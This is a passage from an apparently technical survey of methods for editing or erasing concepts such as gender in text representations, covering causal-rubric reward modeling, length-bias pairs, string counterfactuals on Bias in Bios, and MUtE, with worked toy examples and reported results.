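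*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a way to train a reward model to ignore features such as bullet points, length and tone without anyone having to list or edit them. The method takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels them a tie. Neither answer is useful for the new question, so these features should not make one better than the other. But the ties cover only irrelevant answers, so a model could fit them and still reward bullet points in relevant ones. The method therefore also includes pairs in which a language model has improved or worsened one genuine quality of an answer.

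Length is easier to edit than most features of style. *CoLD* (2025) studies models that score each step of a mathematical solution. It pairs a step with a longer version that repeats or paraphrases it without affecting its correctness. The researchers checked 300 pairs by hand for changes in meaning and trained a second, smaller model to estimate the length bias.

### Turning an edited representation back into text

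A different approach is to edit the representation first and then find the text that matches it. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, call the result a string counterfactual. If h is the encoder, e is a change to the representation, and h⁻¹ is a model that turns representations into text, the new text is

x′ = h⁻¹(e(h(x)))

The decoder, h⁻¹, generates a candidate text, then repeatedly encodes it, compares the result with the target representation, and revises the text.

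They applied this to short texts from *Bias in Bios* with three kinds of change. LEACE erases gender. MiMiC moves the representations of one gender so that their average and spread match those of the other. MiMiC+ then pushes them further in the direction of the difference between the averages. MiMiC raised the share of men's biographies that readers took to describe women from 10% to 86%, and the share of women's biographies that they took to describe men from 3% to 82%. LEACE didn't make the texts neutral, since readers took 66% of the women's biographies it changed to describe men.

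In the new texts, pronouns and names changed as expected, but biographies of male doctors often lost the title "Dr." and gained "Ms". Words such as "maternal" and "domestic" became more common in biographies changed from male to female, while "developer" and "managers" became more common in those changed from female to male. MiMiC+ turned a Florida lawyer named Barry Wax into a woman who practises family law, including child custody. Some errors come from the decoder, which can also alter numbers and places, so Avitan and colleagues compared the results with texts they had encoded and decoded without editing.

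They then added the new texts to the training data of an occupation classifier. The gap between how well it recognised men's and women's occupations fell from 14.3 points to 12.1 with MiMiC and 10.6 with MiMiC+, and accuracy fell by less than a point. Deleting the gender words from the biographies reduced the gap to 11.2, and only MiMiC+ did better.

### Why the text inherits the direction's faults

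All three changes rely on gender labels, so they can't distinguish gender from whatever correlates with it. In the (m, p) example, let m be occupation, with +1 for surgeons, and p be gender, with +1 for men. The correct edit adds (0, 2), which changes only gender. Adding the difference between the group averages, (1.6, 2), moves a female nurse from (−1, −1) to (0.6, 1), which also puts her occupation value on the surgeons' side. A perfect decoder would turn that into the biography of a man who sounds more like a surgeon than a nurse, but augmentation would still label it "nurse".

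A pairing loss would do no better. To give both members of such a pair the same score, a linear classifier needs weights proportional to (1, −0.8), so it computes m − 0.8p, the same mixture LEACE produced in this example. Turning the edited representation into fluent text adds no information about which part of the change was due to gender.

The text does make the fault visible, though. A reader can see that "Dr." has become "Ms", but couldn't detect the missing doctorate by looking at a vector of 768 numbers. The reader could then reject the edit or conclude that the direction needs correcting.

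### Deriving erasure and editing from one map

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) uses the same maps to erase a concept and to change it. The method groups representations by their value of the concept and learns a reversible map from each group to a shared distribution. Applying each group's map erases the concept, because all the groups then have the same distribution. Applying one group's map and then the inverse of another's produces a counterfactual, a representation with the concept changed to the second group's value.

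Suppose the representation is a single number, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 among women, and an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 among men. A woman at 2 and a man at 7 are both one standard deviation above their group's average, so erasure turns both numbers into 1, and each is the other's counterfactual. Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so MUtE repeatedly rotates them and adjusts each dimension until both groups are close to a standard bell curve. A classifier's prediction determines which map is used, so a misclassified text goes through the wrong one.

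When used to erase a concept, MUtE reduced the accuracy of neural probes to about that of a constant guess. On the biographies, occupation accuracy fell from 80.0% to 70.2%, a much smaller loss than with two earlier nonlinear methods. Saillenfest also used the counterfactual representations directly as training data, without decoding them. On the biographies, this reduced the gap between men and women from 0.171 to 0.105 and accuracy from 78.3% to 76.1%. On tweets, where the concept was race, the gap fell from 0.155 to 0.109 with almost no loss of accuracy. This approach is attractive for concepts that are hard to express in words, because it doesn't require anyone to rewrite the text.

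To see what the maps do to individual texts, Saillenfest changed the gender in the representations of 628 short biographies and decoded the results into text. For comparison, he swapped the gender words in the biographies by rule, then encoded and decoded the swapped texts. The table shows how many of the gender words in the output matched the new gender, and how closely the output's wording matched the rule-based version on a scale from 0 to 100.

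| Source of the edited representation | Gender words correct (%) | Match in wording |
|---|---|---|
| Word swap in the text | 98 | 78.7 |
| Difference between group averages | 46 | 61.0 |
| Matching averages and spread | 65 | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85 | 32.9 |

The decoder does well when given the representation of a properly edited text, so most of the errors in the other rows must come from the edits to the representation. MUtE changes gender more reliably than the simpler methods but disturbs more of the text. In one case, it changed a man with a degree from Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania into a woman whose college was in South Carolina.

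Matching the groups' distributions more exactly wouldn't stop the map from changing people's occupations. In the (m, p) example, 90% of the women are nurses and only 10% of the men are, so any map that gives the women's biographies the same distribution as the men's must change the occupation of at least 80% of the women. Gender and occupation are much less correlated in the real biographies, so fewer occupations should change. Fitting a separate map for each occupation would avoid forcing these changes, but it would require texts labelled with both gender and occupation. One advantage of MUtE is that the two sets of labels can come from different texts.
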